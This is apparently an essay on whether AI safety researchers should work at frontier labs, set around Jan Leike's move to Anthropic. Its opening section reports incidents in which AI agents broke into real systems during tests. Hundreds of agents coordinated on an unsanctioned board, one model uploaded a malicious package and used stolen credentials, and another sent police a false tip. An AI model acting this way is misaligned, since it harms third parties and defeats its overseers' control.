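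Both companies also lost control of AI agents during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), there were roughly 700 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another.

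On 30 July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude models, and it later found a fourth, which dated from January. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was testing without the safeguards it puts on released models.

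Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not found misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the same kind of task, Mythos 5 did severe harm about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%.

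The OpenAI incident looks worse in one respect, because hundreds of agents cooperated. Anthropic found no coordination in its own cases and no attempt to hide what had happened. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own model and had only just agreed to an independent investigation by METR, while outsiders had investigated OpenAI's agents. We also can't rank the companies by their number of incidents, because that number depends on how thoroughly each company searches. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and a company that searched fewer might have found nothing.

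Less serious cases followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got round restrictions on data. Some involved US government sites. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a July test on randomly chosen web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. Fortune also notes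 that in September OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models.

European regulators have so far treated the companies alike. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both over the break-ins. The investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027 and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during testing.

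### Better than the alternatives

In October 2026, Anthropic's critics and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the company's whole record. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies in the interest of AI safety, listed nine reasons for doubt, including $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the dropped pause commitment. He also cited a draft bill that would have overridden much state law on AI, and a letter to Congress attributing the break-ins to the configuration error, a claim Anthropic later walked back.

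Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and listed in reply decisions that had lost the company money or political favour. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China.

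Costly decisions are better evidence than statements of intent, because a company that cared only about profit would be less likely to make them. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial and did not think the decisions were schemes, but he believed that other considerations had compelled Anthropic to make several of them. He described Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate, and wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

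That ranking is more favourable than the incidents alone would support, but less comforting than the one many people drew from Leike's move in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks its value depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment mainly requires competence and care, Anthropic could correct its mistakes and succeed. If it is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever lab is ahead.

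## Switching labs or leaving the industry

When Leike lost confidence in OpenAI, he could have gone to a nonprofit, a university or a government institute rather than a competitor. The case for joining another lab rests on four claims:

1. The research needs a frontier lab's models and compute.
2. The research reduces risk more than it accelerates AI, meaning that it brings powerful AI closer and leaves less time to make it safe.
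3. Labs differ enough for the choice between them to matter.
4. A researcher's judgement survives the pay and the influence of colleagues.

Someone who thinks the labs are all alike has little reason to switch between them, but rejecting any of the other claims is a reason to leave the industry, however good the best lab is.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers most of the arguments. 80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of people it considers experts, and its recommendation begins "it's complicated". It also discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

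### Models and compute

Safety researchers inside a lab may get stronger models, more compute, better information and stronger collaborators, according to 80,000 Hours. These advantages matter for only some projects in Leike's field. Outsiders could have used public models to do much of the published work, but only Anthropic's staff could correct deception in an unfinished Claude.

There are also many more places to work outside the labs than there used to be. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, and several university groups. Critics of working at labs add that the labs now hire so selectively that anyone who gets an offer could do good research elsewhere.

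Some work is better done from outside a lab. Anthropic's own staff, for example, cannot provide an independent check on Anthropic, however much compute they have. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and arranged to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that people could build the technical means to do it. Political will was missing, and so was legal cover, since companies that agreed to slow down together would risk breaking competition law. Benton doubted that the will would appear while only the companies could see what their newest systems could do, because a lab could lose control of a system without the public ever finding out.

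Outsiders mostly see what a lab chooses to show them. METR's investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to look into the Hugging Face break-in. Benton wants companies to face stricter incident-reporting rules and independent assessment, which would make outside work less dependent on their goodwill.

Another argument for working at a lab is that an employee can raise the alarm. Critics answer that labs restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that the danger may grow without any single event that would convince outsiders. Leike is senior enough that the first objection hardly applies to him, but the other two do.

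### Acceleration

80,000 Hours considers acceleration a very powerful argument against working at a lab, because nearly every job there helps the company build more capable AI. Even alignment research can have this effect, because a model that does what people want is more useful and so attracts more customers and investment.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike had a large part in. In his resignation thread, he credited his team with InstructGPT, which he called the first large language model trained this way. OpenAI then used the technique to make ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

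The same objection applies to Leike's plan to automate alignment research, because a lab could use the automated researchers to make models more capable. Leike expected companies to automate most of the engineering anyway, but that answers the objection only if his team's work does not help them do it sooner.

The harshest critics say that no lab has a workable plan for aligning superintelligence, and that safety research mostly gives labs an excuse to keep building. They expect building an aligned superintelligence to take far more resources than building one that merely works, and the labs spend most of their money on the latter. These critics therefore think one more safety researcher barely improves the odds. Some also say that founding a safety-focused competitor to OpenAI sped up the race more than its research could make up for.

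People who work at labs often agree that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk and related questions at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out Claude's intended character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He saw no adequate plan either, and thought a wiser world would not let any company, Anthropic included, try to build superintelligence.

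Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks others would try to build superintelligence anyway, which is the only justification he accepts for trying to build it. If he is right, a researcher who leaves does not prevent it, and the lack of a plan for making it safe becomes a reason to do more alignment research. But every lab can make this argument about its rivals, and each lab that acts on it strengthens it for the others. Carlsmith replies that some competitors would carry on whatever anyone else did. He therefore supports enforceable global limits but does not think Anthropic should shut down on its own.

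Slowing down could also have risks. 80,000 Hours points out that if research pauses while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress may be more sudden when it resumes, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. But this argument is about the timing of progress in general and does little to show that a particular researcher should help speed it up.

80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that people needn't worry about contributing to acceleration because someone else would have taken the job. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and good candidates are scarce. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher's work removes 10 units of risk and adds 4 through acceleration, a net reduction of 6. If the next candidate would have done 80% as much of both, taking the job removes only 2 extra units and adds 0.8, a net reduction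 of 1.2. Being replaceable makes the researcher's effect smaller, but it changes whether that effect is good or harmful only if the replacement would have had a different balance of the two, for instance by doing the same amount for the product and less for safety.

By the same arithmetic, taking a useful job does less good if others could do it nearly as well. In the example, an outside job that removes 2 units of risk and that nobody else would take is better than the lab job.

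### Differences between labs

Anthropic has a modest advantage over OpenAI, judging by their conduct. 80,000 Hours said in 2024 that some labs were probably much more responsible than others. It cited AI Lab Watch, a site that scored companies' safety practices and put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But 80,000 Hours expected commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike.

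Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and, according to The Next Web, was leaving the industry altogether. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he distinguished between their staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

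Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios (*Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was afraid that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This prediction is based on incentives, so anyone can assess it without having worked there. Leike's criticism of OpenAI was vague, but it described what he thought had already happened during his three years at the company.

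A researcher could also accept that Anthropic is the most careful lab and still have reasons not to join. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic* warns that even supposedly good actors might use powerful AI to lock in their own values. Carlsmith worried that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's safety talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He joined anyway, mainly because he thought the job suited him and mattered more there than elsewhere.

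A lab's general conduct matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful at any lab, while working in communications helps only if the company is a force for good. Alignment research falls in between. Anyone can use the results if the lab publishes them, but they affect the lab's own models only if its managers fund the work and act on the findings. Leike's team had been short of compute, so he had a practical reason to move even if the two companies were equally responsible in other ways.

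### Pay and colleagues

Labs pay well and often reward people for staying, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns part of a lab.

Colleagues may influence employees more than money does. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against lab jobs because employees can absorb the views around them without good reason. A commenter replying to a post by Hubinger (evhub) made a similar point about Anthropic, saying that the effect is hard to notice or avoid, even for people sincerely trying to work on what matters.

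Some people risk or give up money when they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI later withdrew its threat to cancel his equity, so he probably kept it, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. These cases don't show how common such decisions are, because people who stay for the money seldom announce it.

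Working at a lab does not seem to stop people from believing in the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

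Pay and colleagues could distort someone's decision to continue work they think is dangerous more easily than their belief that it is dangerous. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether someone decided to continue for good reasons, and that person may not know either.

Carlsmith took precautions, though they depend on his noticing if his judgement starts to slip. He had published his main views on AI before joining, and he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he got approval for anything specifically about his work there. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to quit. He still took the equity, and when a reader challenged him, he accepted that it was a conflict of interest but said he would keep it for now, partly to donate and partly for his own and his family's security.

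### Why Hubinger stayed

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. In his reply, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". He did not say why he was staying, though The Next Web inferred that he had decided the logic of the race was good enough to keep working under.

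Three years before he first joined Anthropic, he had left OpenAI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, so he had already tried leaving the industry. He said he joined Anthropic because he found language models increasingly frightening and wanted to be closer to them, and because he thought Anthropic was doing some of the best safety research anywhere. He accepted that its work on more capable models increased competition between labs. But because he was pessimistic about AI risk in general, he favoured "high-variance bets", such as building cutting-edge models to study them and to gain influence over other labs. He called himself "quite uncertain" about Anthropic's strategy.

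Someone who already expects a bad outcome has more reason to gamble on building cutting-edge models. But pessimism is also a reason to try to stop the race, and the gamble can leave everyone worse off if it fails. Hubinger had seen it as a point in Anthropic's favour that the company did not publish its capability advances, a policy meant to limit this harm. Withholding them does much less to limit competition now that Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world.

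He has stayed and still argued for a slowdown. Writing as evhub, he proposed requiring every lab to spend a minimum share of its compute on alignment research and related work. He thought this would be easy to enforce because many employees know how their company uses its compute and could report a violation. One commenter thought the proposal far less useful than a global halt, and another replied that it was much more achievable.

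Coxon asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but researchers can call for different conditions without resigning.

### A new lab or a board seat

In June 2024, Sutskever cofounded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence, instead of joining an existing one or leaving the industry. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan avoids the pressure to release products that Leike had complained about at OpenAI. But Safe Superintelligence is also one more company trying to build superintelligence, and its investors may not wait indefinitely for a product.

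Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021, the year Leike joined. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, an organisation that has since investigated OpenAI. He later worked on AI safety for the US government. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, which gives him some authority over OpenAI without building its models. Many researchers could work for an evaluator, though very few will be offered a board seat.

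### What Leike's choice relied on

Leike has explained only parts of his reasoning. He complained about compute, so he probably thought no outside group could give him what he needed. That would also help explain why he chose a company that already had leading models, although he may not have known what Sutskever was planning.

Leike called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, but he did not discuss in his resignation thread or his announcement whether the good his research might do outweighs any acceleration it might cause. He presumably thinks it does, since he has continued.

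Leike's demand that OpenAI become a "safety-first AGI company" implies that labs can differ in ways that matter. The idea that Anthropic was already closer to that ideal is an inference from his decision to move there.

Leike did not discuss whether working at a lab would affect his judgement. The timing of his thread suggests that he did not let money determine what he said about OpenAI. His growing optimism about alignment since joining Anthropic is harder to interpret. He gave evidence for it, but someone slowly adopting an employer's outlook might also become more optimistic and find evidence for it. Hubinger also works on alignment at Anthropic and is much more worried, so working there evidently does not lead everyone to the same view.
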